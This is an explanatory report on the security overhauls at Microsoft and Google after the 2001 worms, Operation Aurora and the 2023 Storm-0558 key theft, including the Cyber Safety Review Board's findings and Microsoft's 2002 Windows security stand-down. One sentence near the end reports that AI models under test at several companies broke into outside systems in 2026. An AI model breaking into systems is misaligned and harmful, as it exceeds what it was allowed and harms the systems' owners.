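# How Microsoft and Google changed their security cultures after major compromises, and what AI labs can learn

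## Three security crises and what followed

After damaging attacks, Microsoft and Google have each tried to change how thousands of their engineers treat security. Microsoft first tried in 2002, after computer worms spread through its customers' servers. Google began in 2010, after intruders from China entered its corporate network. Microsoft tried again in November 2023, a few months after a China-based group used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials.

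Security culture is the set of shared habits and incentives that decide what people do when security conflicts with speed, cost or convenience. UK Government Security defines it more broadly, as the way an organisation's members understand security and behave towards it, and attributes that behaviour partly to how well security measures work for the people subject to them. An outsider can sometimes observe culture in the narrower sense. In 2021, for example, Microsoft stopped replacing certain secret keys by hand because the work had contributed to a large outage, and in 2023 the attackers used one of the keys it had left in place. Such habits change slowly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns leaders in *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security* that building a security culture is not a one-off exercise, and the dates of the three cases support this.

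| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2001 | The security firm eEye publishes a flaw in Microsoft's web server |
| 19 July 2001 | The Code Red worm infects more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours |
| 18 September 2001 | The Nimda worm spreads through Windows computers and servers |
| 15 January 2002 | Bill Gates's memo to all staff begins Trustworthy Computing, Microsoft's security programme |
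| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects intruders in its corporate network (Operation Aurora) |
| 12 January 2010 | Google discloses the attack |
| 2014 | Google describes BeyondCorp, its replacement for trust in the office network |
| May and June 2023 | The group Storm-0558 reads mailboxes in Microsoft's Exchange Online |
| 2 November 2023 | Microsoft launches the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) |
| 2 April 2024 | The US government publishes the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings on the 2023 intrusion |
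| 3 May 2024 | Microsoft expands SFI and tells staff to put security above all else |
| 10 July 2026 | Microsoft publishes a further progress report on SFI |

### Worms in customers' servers, 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without any action by their users. Code Red infected computers through Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server for Windows. One component of IIS did not check the length of the data it received, so an attacker could send too much and have the excess run as a program with full control of the machine. Microsoft issued a patch on the day eEye published the flaw, but a great many owners never installed it.

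The first version of the worm, released on 12 July, spread slowly because its author had made a mistake. Every infected machine generated the same "random" list of addresses to attack, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. A version without the mistake appeared a week later. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, tracked it from networks in San Diego and Berkeley and saw it infect more than 2,000 new machines each minute at its peak. The internet providers with the most infected customers served homes and small businesses, where there was often no professional administrator to install a patch. The worm even infected Microsoft's own update site, and many machines were reinfected while their owners were trying to patch them.

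Code Red did little lasting harm, which Moore and Shannon attribute to luck. The worm had a preset stopping time, and its planned attack on the White House website was easy to deflect because it targeted a fixed numerical address. Nimda, two months later, was harder to contain. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001), a warning from the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists five routes of infection, including email, shared folders, infected websites and the back doors left by a successor to Code Red. On a computer with an older version of Internet Explorer, previewing the email was enough to cause infection. CERT/CC advised that the only safe cure was to wipe the disk and reinstall everything.

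Microsoft then came under commercial pressure. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) noted that such advice carried considerable weight with company boards. Cherry's *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (2001) reported that within days the Windows division was reviewing its security tools and telephoning key customers. That autumn Microsoft also launched a programme of security management tools for customers, which a Microsoft interviewee told DevX was a response to the two worms.

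The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws, had been struggling for some time. It was still part of the Windows Server marketing organisation when Christopher Budd joined in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), Budd recalled that the team kept a list of product groups' excuses for not fixing flaws, such as "It's just a theoretical issue", and that the 2001 worms pushed the team to breaking point.

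So the 2002 overhaul was a response to attacks on customers far more than to any theft from Microsoft. Microsoft (2000) disclosed that it had tracked an intruder in its corporate network from 14 to 25 October 2000, and that the intruder might have seen source code for a future product. The company found no evidence of access to the source code of Windows or Office, and said the intruder had not used a flaw in a Microsoft product. Insiders who later described how the Gates memo came about emphasized the worms and did not mention this break-in.

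### Intruders inside Google, 2009

Google's crisis began when attackers operating from China stole its intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large firms. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, disclosed the attacks in *A new approach to China* (2010). The company believed a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached two accounts and saw only account details and subject lines.

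During the investigation, Google also found that outsiders had routinely accessed the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights advocates in the United States, China and Europe. It ruled out a breach of its own systems as the cause of these intrusions. The likely causes were malicious software on the advocates' computers or phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to trick people into giving up their passwords. In 2009, an intruder inside a company's network could expect to reach much more than the single account that a phished password typically opens.

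The reason was the network perimeter, the boundary of firewalls that separates a company's internal network from the internet. Google (2019) later described this model as one in which a device gets access to services because it is connected to a privileged network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that once attackers are through the boundary, they have fairly easy access to everything behind it. Kent Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described the model as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Google responded with BeyondCorp, a system that grants access according to the user and the device, whatever network they are on.

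Walker also traced the founding of Project Zero to Aurora. This Google team looks for zero-day flaws in Google's and other companies' software. *Zero day attack*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines such an attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Code Red exploited a flaw that had been public for a month, so prompt patching would have stopped it. But a zero-day flaw has no patch, because the software's maker doesn't yet know about it. A company therefore has to plan for some attackers getting in and limit what they can reach.

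### A stolen key at Microsoft, 2023

Microsoft had sold software for customers to install and run, but between the Gates memo and the third crisis it increasingly ran the software for them. In a collection of recollections that Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud service, said the company now had to operate its software securely as well as write it securely.

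After someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues an authentication token, a piece of data that the user's browser sends with each later request in place of the password. The system signs every token with a signing key, a secret that only it should hold, and the service checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for people who never signed in, without needing their passwords.

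Storm-0558 did that in May and June 2023, using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and a flaw that let a key for consumer accounts open business mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board, a public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government, published its findings on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024).

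The Board also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had drifted away from what Gates asked of it in 2002. (It describes Gates as chief executive at the time, but he was chairman and chief software architect.) It noted that industry researchers link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora. If they are right, the same group was involved in two of the three crises. That would strengthen the Board's complaint that Microsoft had not given enough priority to rebuilding its older systems, while other large cloud providers had worked on their identity systems in response to attacks of this kind.

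### Why each failure needed its own repair

In 2001 the faulty code ran on machines that customers owned. Microsoft could publish a patch but could not install it for them, so a lasting fix had to be made before a product shipped, by reducing flaws and turning on fewer features by default. Windows Server 2003 shipped with its web server, IIS, disabled, so administrators who wanted it had to turn it on and would know it was there. Microsoft (2003) explained that many customers might previously not have realised they were running a web server.

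Google's internal network gave wide access to anyone who got in, and better code in boxed products would have done little about that. Google had to change how much access being on the network gave.

The 2023 crisis was different again, because customers had nothing to patch. Only Microsoft could revoke the key, and it did so within days of discovering the forgery. This central control made the fix fast, but it also made the compromise more dangerous, since one key had given access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft therefore focused its repairs on keys, tokens and accounts. Microsoft (2023) announced that it was moving its signing keys into hardened hardware and would replace them automatically, with no human access. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft extended the work to its tenants, the separate areas into which a cloud service divides its customers and internal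 teams, and promised to close the paths an intruder could use to move between them.

The three overlap. Storm-0558 needed a software flaw as well as a key, and Google was running its own cloud service when intruders entered its network. Still, the distinction explains why Microsoft remained exposed in 2023 after two decades of work on secure software. Much of that work covered how engineers write code, while the decision to stop replacing keys was part of running a service.

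### Telling whether engineers changed what they did

A leadership action changed engineering behaviour if engineers stopped, delayed, refused, redesigned or retired some piece of work because of it. Memos, training counts and budgets do not show this on their own. In his May 2024 memo, *Prioritizing security above all else*, Satya Nadella emphatically ordered Microsoft's staff to put security first. More than 99% of Microsoft's full-time employees have completed a mandatory course that covers security, according to the company's *Securing our future* (2026). Walker said Google committed $10 billion to cybersecurity over five years. Any of these may have done good, but an engineer can read the memo and pass the course without changing what code they ship or when they ship it.

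Other items in the companies' accounts do meet the test, or come close. Early in 2002 Microsoft ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to halt development for ten weeks of security work. It then rebuilt IIS and removed a feature for finding nearby devices from Windows Server 2003 because servers did not need it. By May 2024 Microsoft had removed 730,000 internal applications under SFI that were out of date or below the new standards. By July 2026 the default settings in its engineering systems blocked 83% of its build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and release software, from fetching components from unapproved sources. That amounts to a standing refusal, which applies without anyone having to remember or decide to enforce it.

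Ten weeks of 11,000 engineers' time in the middle of a product cycle was a real sacrifice, and it is much better evidence of Microsoft's priorities than the 1.4 million retired applications it reported in July 2026. Those applications were unused, so few teams will have fought to keep them.

The hard part of the test is showing that the memo caused the change. In October 2001 the team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications, asked Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, to look at some flaws it had found. The team then paused development, trained everyone and looked for more flaws. By Howard's account in Microsoft's anniversary collection, this was some three months before the Gates memo. The memo therefore cannot have caused that stoppage, though it may well have caused the much larger one that followed. Budd remembers the memo as ending the product groups'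 resistance to fixing flaws. Budd was there, and the claim is plausible, but it comes from a member of the team that the memo rescued. A flaw that a product group had refused to fix in 2001 and fixed in 2002 would be stronger evidence.

A company that passes the test also does not become safe at once. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, followed within about two years of the memo, and Budd judged them more damaging than those of 2001. Customers were still running a lot of software that Microsoft had written under its old habits, so even a complete change among its engineers in 2002 would have taken years to reduce the number of successful attacks. Most of the figures on engineering work come from the companies, which choose what to count. The main exception is the Board's review of the 2023 intrusion, for which outsiders chose the questions and Microsoft cooperated fully, with briefings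 and written submissions.

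## How the Storm-0558 break-in was investigated

After Storm-0558 read its victims' mail in 2023, Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board each investigated what had failed. Microsoft tried to find out how the attackers had obtained its signing key. The Board examined the same question and also asked which of Microsoft's decisions had made one old key so useful. Neither learned how the group got the key, but the Board traced most of the other causes in enough detail to tell which fixes would have stopped the intrusion and which would only have made it smaller.

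### An alert from a log that cost extra

The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, about a month after the group first got into victims' accounts, State's security centre noticed odd access to its mail systems. The next day, a rule written by State's analysts and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. State's rules compared the applications opening each mailbox with the ones that normally did. The rule had given false alarms before and the new activity might have been innocent, but State investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

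The rule drew on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, later imitated the group's method of extracting mail and concluded that the intruders would inevitably have left entries in the log, but organisations without the licence had no such entries to check.

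Microsoft switched the log on for the victims it had identified, but customers on cheaper licences could not get the earlier data because Microsoft had never collected it. Microsoft alerted the Commerce Department on 23 June. The department first heard that the break-in dated from 21 June, but other records that Microsoft later supplied moved the date back to 6 June.

The Board said that charging extra for security logs should stop, and Microsoft had by then begun to drop the charge. The Board also asked all cloud providers to log every access to customers' business data and keep the logs for at least six months at no charge. But free logs would probably have helped other organisations less than State's success suggests. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed logs in any detail and that smaller ones would find it hard. State had spent three years learning what unusual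 access to its mailboxes looked like.

### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft first suspected the usual causes, stolen credentials or a compromised device. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but this did not help the investigation. On 26 June, ten days after State's warning, Microsoft realised that the tokens were signed with its 2016 consumer key, which should no longer have been used to sign anything. (The Board says the key was revoked on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order.) On 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in senior leaders and the board of directors.

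Revoking the key helped the investigators as well as the victims. Microsoft's own systems were not using it, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery, and the company could count the victims by searching its logs for those tokens. At least 391 of the 503 individual accounts were in the United States. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the group could have used the key to sign tokens for many kinds of application besides email. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to reduce the risk of detection.

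Working out how the key was stolen was much harder. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider copying the key at its creation to an adversary breaking the encryption with a quantum computer. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it today. This was a sensible approach, since closing a possible route is useful even if the thief took a different one. But nine months later Microsoft still could not say how or when the thief had taken the key, because it did not have the logs. The Board now wants providers to log all access to signing keys and to keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

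Storm-0558 may have stolen the key during an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G networking company, and it believes that the group had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured an authentication token and reused it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. Between April and August 2021 the group had access to sensitive identity data and looked for documents on how Microsoft manages Azure. This is the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knows of, and the group's interests fit, but there is no direct evidence that it took the key then.

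On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation linking the stolen signing key to an engineer's compromised account. When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to examine. According to Microsoft's post, the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the dump had wrongly included the key. Microsoft had then moved the dump to a debugging environment on its corporate network, which the engineer's compromised account could access. Microsoft conceded that it had no logs of the theft, but called this the most probable mechanism and said its technical investigation was over.

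Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised this soon after publishing its post. The company considered the errors "not material". When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and only after repeated questions.

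The Board was right that this mattered. A customer who believed the September post could assume that Microsoft had found the hole and closed it. In fact, nobody knew whether it was still open or whether the group had used it to take other keys. Microsoft kept investigating, but the mistake misled the people who were deciding how far to trust its cloud.

### Which repairs would have stopped it

The table lists each link, the decision behind it and the likely effect of fixing only that link. The judgements on the old key, the validation flaw and the forged tokens largely follow the Board's own. The others are inferences from its findings.

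| Link | What left it open | Effect of closing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised laptop joins the network | Microsoft gave an acquired engineer credentials without detecting the compromise | Would probably have prevented the 2021 intrusion; unknown for 2023 |
| The key leaves the signing system | Microsoft protected the key too weakly and logged too little to trace a theft | Unknown, because the route is unknown |
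| The key still works in 2023 | Microsoft delayed its retirement, stopped replacing keys by hand and had not automated the job | Stopped this intrusion |
| Nobody hears that the key is old | Microsoft built no alert for the age of active keys | Stopped it only if someone had acted on the alert |
| A consumer key opens business mail | Microsoft published both kinds of key in one place without adequately updating the code that told them apart | Narrowed it to individual accounts |
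| The mail service accepts forged tokens | Microsoft had no control that recognised tokens it had not issued | Probably stopped or exposed it |
| Victims cannot see the access | Microsoft sold the necessary log as an extra | Shortened it for customers who analysed the log |

Microsoft had designed its consumer identity system more than twenty years earlier, and staff replaced its signing keys infrequently and by hand. The company had automated key replacement for business accounts and meant to do the same for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. That same year, it stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether after an outage linked to the manual process.

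Suspending the procedure for a few weeks after it caused an outage would have been easy to defend, but the suspension was still in force two years later, and the automation was still unfinished.

The Board lists three things that would each have made the key invalid by 2023: continuing to replace keys by hand, finishing the automation, or adding an alert for old keys. The alert is doubtful because Microsoft already knew it had postponed the key's retirement, so another reminder would have achieved nothing unless someone with the authority to risk a second outage had acted on it. Frequent replacement would have prevented what happened in May 2023 by limiting how long a stolen key worked, but it does not prevent theft. If the group took the key in 2021, it could have used it until it expired, and might have obtained a newer one by the same unknown route.

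The validation flaw arose after customers asked for a single place where applications could look up the current signing keys for consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one, but the software kits that it and its partners used to check tokens did not properly distinguish the two kinds of key, so some applications, including mail, accepted either. Without this flaw, the stolen key would still have exposed the individual accounts, some of which belonged to current and former officials, but not the State and Commerce departments or the other 20 organisations.

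Microsoft knew that it had stopped replacing keys, but it did not know about this flaw until the attack. Investigators who recorded both as "technical errors" would miss that they need different fixes. A company can fix a flaw with better code and testing. To prevent a known lapse like the one in key replacement, it has to change who can postpone security work, for how long, and who is told about the delay.

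### From errors to culture

The Board gave seven grounds for its verdict that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of its key and relied on a customer to notice something wrong.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It failed to detect the compromised laptop from Affirmed before letting it onto the corporate network.
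5. It left its inaccurate account of the theft uncorrected for months.
6. A different group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, got into sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems, as Microsoft disclosed from January 2024.
7. So much depends on Microsoft's products that the company has to meet the highest standards.

The Board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable alone, but it based its verdict on the pattern. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, a Board member who directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency at the time, said that decisions to give enterprise security a low priority were a root cause.

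If culture is what people do when security conflicts with something else, some of the Board's reasons for criticizing Microsoft's culture are much stronger than others. The importance of Microsoft's products is a reason its culture should be good, but it isn't evidence of how good the culture was. The Russian intrusion fell outside the Board's review, so the Board could note it but could not trace it to anyone's decision. Even a company that took security seriously might have missed the compromised laptop and the validation flaw.

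The better evidence comes from cases where Microsoft could see that security, or candour about it, conflicted with another goal, and chose the other goal. It stopped replacing keys because it wanted to avoid another outage, and it let other work come before the automation that would have made replacing them safe. It charged for a log that customers needed to detect intruders, and it left a misleading post online while deciding when to correct it.

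The comparison with competitors partly answers the objection that any intrusion looks avoidable afterwards. The security industry has linked Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora and to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, a maker of sign-in devices, and the other major cloud providers had acted on such attacks. Google, for example, had moved as far as possible to tokens that it can check against a record of those it issued. So Microsoft had the same warning and responded less. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the competitors did, however. The Board says that each practice it recommends is used by at least one major provider, not that any provider uses them all. Google also had a much stronger reason to act early, because it had been a victim of Aurora.

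A rival explanation is that Microsoft neglected one old system and was otherwise in decent shape. Its automated key replacement for business accounts fits this quite well. The published review does not settle the matter, because it does not identify who decided to halt key replacement or record whether any engineer objected, and it includes no budgets or staff survey.

ProPublica reported on 13 June 2024 that Microsoft had for years dismissed an employee's warnings about a flaw in another sign-in product. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that day and said he had not had a chance to read the article. According to Miller's *TRANSCRIPT* (2024) of the hearing, ProPublica attributed the dismissals to fear of losing government business. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said Russian hackers later used the flaw in the SolarWinds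 attacks of 2020. If ProPublica's account is right, Microsoft made the same kind of choice about a second product, and did so for a commercial motive that the Board's report mostly leaves readers to infer.

Both cases concern sign-in systems, and together they are good evidence that Microsoft's leaders repeatedly put other goals ahead of the security of those systems. The Board went further and judged the whole company's culture. Its verdict may well be right, but the Board did not measure how engineers elsewhere in Microsoft behaved.

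### What Microsoft accepted

The Board directed four of its 25 recommendations at Microsoft, though two of them also apply to its competitors. It wanted the chief executive and the directors to work on the company's security culture themselves, publish a plan with dates, and hold leaders at every level to it. It asked Microsoft to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also called on Microsoft and other providers to take responsibility for how secure their customers are, and to include security logs in the basic service.

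In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted Microsoft's responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, apologised to those affected and promised to act on all 16 recommendations that applied to the company. The Board had addressed four of these to Microsoft specifically and 12 to all cloud providers. Smith said Microsoft had added 18 objectives of its own and invited CISA to a detailed briefing on the plans. The company also changed its security governance and executive pay.

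Microsoft's complete agreement with the report was very different from calling an error immaterial. It was also the easier course for a company that, by an estimate Thompson cited, supplied 85% of the federal government's productivity software. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, had said he wanted to hear where Microsoft thought the report might be wrong. The public would have learned more from a few specific objections, or from an account of who had postponed the work on keys and why. Thompson pointed out at the hearing that nobody yet knew how the group had obtained the key.

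It is hard to say how much of the later overhaul was due to the Board. Jeff Greene, who advised the Board's chair during the review, gives it a lot of credit in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), presenting Nadella's order to put security first as a response to the Board's report. The order came a month after the report and echoes it closely. But according to Smith, Microsoft had begun the Secure Future Initiative the previous November and had expanded it in January, after the Russian attack. The engineering repairs were under way before the Board reported, though Microsoft didn't explicitly commit to changing its culture until afterwards.

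### What outsiders could add

Microsoft had advantages in investigating its own systems because it had the logs, though they were limited, and the engineers who had built the software. CISA tried to reproduce the intrusion but could not forge a token because it did not have the key. Much of the technical account in the Board's report comes from Microsoft, and the Board got no closer than Microsoft to explaining how the key was stolen.

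The Board could ask about matters that Microsoft's engineers had little reason or standing to pursue. It kept asking about the September post until Microsoft corrected it. It persuaded Google, Amazon and Oracle to describe how they protected their own identity systems, which they would probably not have done for a competitor. As an outside body, it could also criticise the priorities of Microsoft's leaders. An internal team investigating one of the 46 hypotheses could find a flaw that had let a key leave Microsoft's systems, but it was in no position to conclude that the chief executive should delay new features.

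The Board was outside Microsoft, but it also had interests in the case. Eight of its 12 participating members represented federal agencies, and the federal government was both a victim of the intrusion and a very large customer of Microsoft. Schneier on Security's *Let's Start Treating Cybersecurity Like It Matters* objected to the number of anonymous sources in the report and found it deferential to Microsoft, although these interests might have made the Board harsh. Security professionals generally praised the report, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*.

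Greene, who led the team that drafted the executive order behind the Board, acknowledges that its design also had weaknesses. The Board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Many of its members came from the technology industry and had to withdraw from cases involving companies they had ties to. Its recommendations reached the secretary of homeland security through CISA, so companies regarded it as part of that agency.

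This last problem did damage in late 2024, when the Board began to review how Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, had broken into US telecommunications companies. CISA was helping the victims, who worried that whatever they told it would reach the Board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He now recommends giving the Board a limited power to compel evidence, moving it out of CISA, and keeping it from reviewing ongoing incidents. A company that commissions an outside review faces a similar risk, because engineers may say less to the people containing an attack if they think their words will appear in a report about who was to blame.

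### The end of the Board's work

Two months before the report on Microsoft came out, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (February 2024) argued that long-term study of such risks needed a body insulated from the market and changes of government. The Board had no such insulation. The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the Board into law, but the Board still rested on an executive order when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

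On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The review of Salt Typhoon's hacking of nine telecommunications companies stopped unfinished. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that in February Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary, had told senators the department planned to reconstitute the Board "at the right time". In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025) on 30 May, senators complained that the dismissals were depriving the public of a full account of the telecommunications intrusions. By September 2025, Greene wrote, the administration had appointed no new members, though it had left the executive order in force.

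Members of Congress proposed new investigative bodies in 2026, after AI models under test at several companies had broken into outside systems. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026) noted in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that AI companies largely controlled the investigation and reporting of such incidents. Markey's board could subpoena witnesses and would examine near misses as well as successful attacks, without assigning legal fault. Its five members would need Senate confirmation and would serve five-year terms, which should make them harder to dismiss. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

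Thompson, who warned companies in 2024 against refusing to cooperate with the Board, is in line to chair the House committee again after the Democrats' victory in the November elections. He told Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, that his priorities were new staff for CISA, money for state and local defenders, better coordination with industry and the secure use of AI, but he did not mention reviving the Board.

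## Putting security ahead of new features

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft to consider holding back new features until its security improved. The company had done this in early 2002, when it stopped work on Windows for about two months while its engineers looked for security flaws. In 2024 it moved a great many engineers to security work but announced no comparable stop. What engineers were doing a month into each effort differed much more than the memos behind the two efforts did.

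### Two memos

Gates, who was chairman while Steve Ballmer was chief executive, told all full-time staff that when new features competed with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security" (text printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). In May 2024, Nadella, who was both chairman and chief executive, was just as blunt about any tradeoff between security and another priority: "your answer is clear: Do security."

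Gates pointed to a security review that the team behind Visual Studio .NET, Microsoft's tools for programmers, had carried out in December, and promised similar reviews in the Windows division and across the company within months. Nadella instead said that new features and support for old systems might have to give way to security. Including old systems was useful because the key stolen in 2023 came from one. He also tied part of senior leaders' pay to security.

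Neither man said how late a product could be or who would be held responsible for a missed deadline. On 1 February 2002, Microsoft took its Windows engineers off feature work.

### How Microsoft stopped Windows

The plan to pause Windows development predated Gates's memo. It was modeled on the .NET team's pause in late 2001, which involved between one and two thousand people and lasted until they were comfortable with the rate at which they were finding flaws. In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson that his group drew up a similar plan for Windows in December and got fairly senior managers to approve it. Years later, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, he recalled a less definite approval, saying that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no".

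In January the group wrote training materials and a checklist. It also built a database that required an individual developer to sign off on each file in Windows. Then about four people trained 8,500 in ten sessions. Program managers, who decide what a feature should do, took a different course from developers and testers.

After training, each team planned the review of its own part of Windows and had to say how it would know when it was finished. The security group received more than 70 of these plans, according to *Microsoft developers feel Windows pain* (Lemos, 2002). Michael Howard, who had helped the .NET team, said managers had to justify leaving a feature on by default if fewer than 90% of users needed it. They also had to plan how to phase out old components that Microsoft kept only for compatibility.

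The teams began on 1 February by making threat models. To make one, a team lists what attackers might want from a component and the interfaces they could use to reach it. The team then estimates how likely harm is and decides on a countermeasure. The teams used the models to decide which code to review and attack first. They gave top priority to the sample code that Microsoft supplied to outside programmers, even though it never ran as part of Windows. Lipner's group knew that customers copied the samples into their own applications with as few changes as possible, so a flaw in a sample would spread.

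In *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, Cherry (2002) reports that the teams divided the rest of the work by role. Program managers reviewed specifications, developers reviewed code, and testers reviewed their test plans. By the end of March the teams had made a batch of design changes and begun fixing flaws. They finished the fixes after returning to normal development.

Some of the changes were small and annoying. Windows used to look for shared program files in the current folder before its own system folder, so an attacker could plant a fake file in the current folder. Microsoft reversed the order. It also made shared folders read-only by default, which blocked Lipner when he tried to copy his data to another machine.

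He remembers the push as chaotic. His group was only one step ahead of the developers, and its threat-modelling methods were "pretty awful". He also thinks it was a mistake to try to turn everyone into a penetration tester, because most developers are not good at attacking a product to find its weaknesses.

### How many people, how long and how much

The published headcounts differ because they count different things. Before the training began, *Microsoft Makes Software Safety a Top Goal* (Markoff, 2002) reported that Microsoft would train 7,000 systems programmers, a figure that may leave out testers and program managers. In July Gates said Microsoft had interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers, which matches Lipner's count of people trained for Windows. Microsoft said in January 2003 that it had trained more than 11,000 people, but that total included other divisions. InternetNews'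 *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* quotes Gates as saying that several thousand engineers outside Windows took the training. So about 8,500 people stopped work on Windows, and the figure of 11,000 sometimes given for the stoppage is probably the number trained, including other divisions.

In an email to customers, Gates said Microsoft had planned to spend 30 days on its security push but took nearly twice that (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) gives a longer period of 10 to 12 weeks, perhaps because some teams returned to feature work later than others.

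*Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that the cost was more than $100 million, most of it from the stoppage. Spread over 8,500 people, that is about $12,000 each for two months, so the figure probably covers pay and overheads but not any sales lost to delay. Microsoft could afford the cost, since it reported a 10% rise in quarterly sales on the day Gates gave the figure.

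It is harder to say which releases slipped because of the push. Microsoft had already delayed Visual Studio .NET for its security audit in December. The halt in Windows development interrupted work on two service packs (collections of fixes for existing versions) and the next server release. Executives told Lemos in February that their schedules allowed for the work. By March Microsoft had delayed the server release and was mainly blaming the push, though Directions on Microsoft (2002) suspected that other development problems might have contributed. In September Lipner still expected the server release that year, but it came out in April 2003, as Windows Server 2003. Two months of security work cannot explain the whole delay, and Microsoft may have emphasized security because it was a respectable reason for being late.

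### Why the third initiative worked

*Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes Gates's memo as the start of Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. *Gates* (Fisher, 2002) identifies the other two as the Secure Windows Initiative and the programme of customer tools that followed the 2001 worms.

The Secure Windows Initiative started with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the flaws, a plan Lipner later called "completely naive". The group switched to advising product teams, which went well, but Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that there were too few specialists to reach everyone. The customer tools helped administrators secure software they already had. Neither initiative took much time away from the engineers writing the next version of Windows.

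Cherry thought the new initiative had a better chance because it came from Microsoft's top executive and covered every product group. That surely helped, but preparation mattered at least as much. Two days after the memo, Markoff reported that Windows development would stop for February. By then the security group had a schedule and a textbook that Howard had co-written, and it had rehearsed with the .NET team. Jim Allchin, who ran Windows, was also ready to act. He told Markoff that an embarrassing flaw in Windows XP the month before had "put me over the edge".

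The memo therefore did not cause the Windows stop, though it probably protected it when the work took twice as long as planned. It also helped spread the practice. Between March and July, the teams for Office, Exchange, SQL Server and other products each stopped for a month or two. Lipner said in 2002 that security work in every development group "simply wouldn't have happened" without the wider initiative. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) likewise says that the pushes disrupted plans and schedules so much that they would have been far harder without top management's support. A leader who wants the same effect should have the trainers, the plan and a pilot ready before sending the memo.

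### Results that outsiders could check

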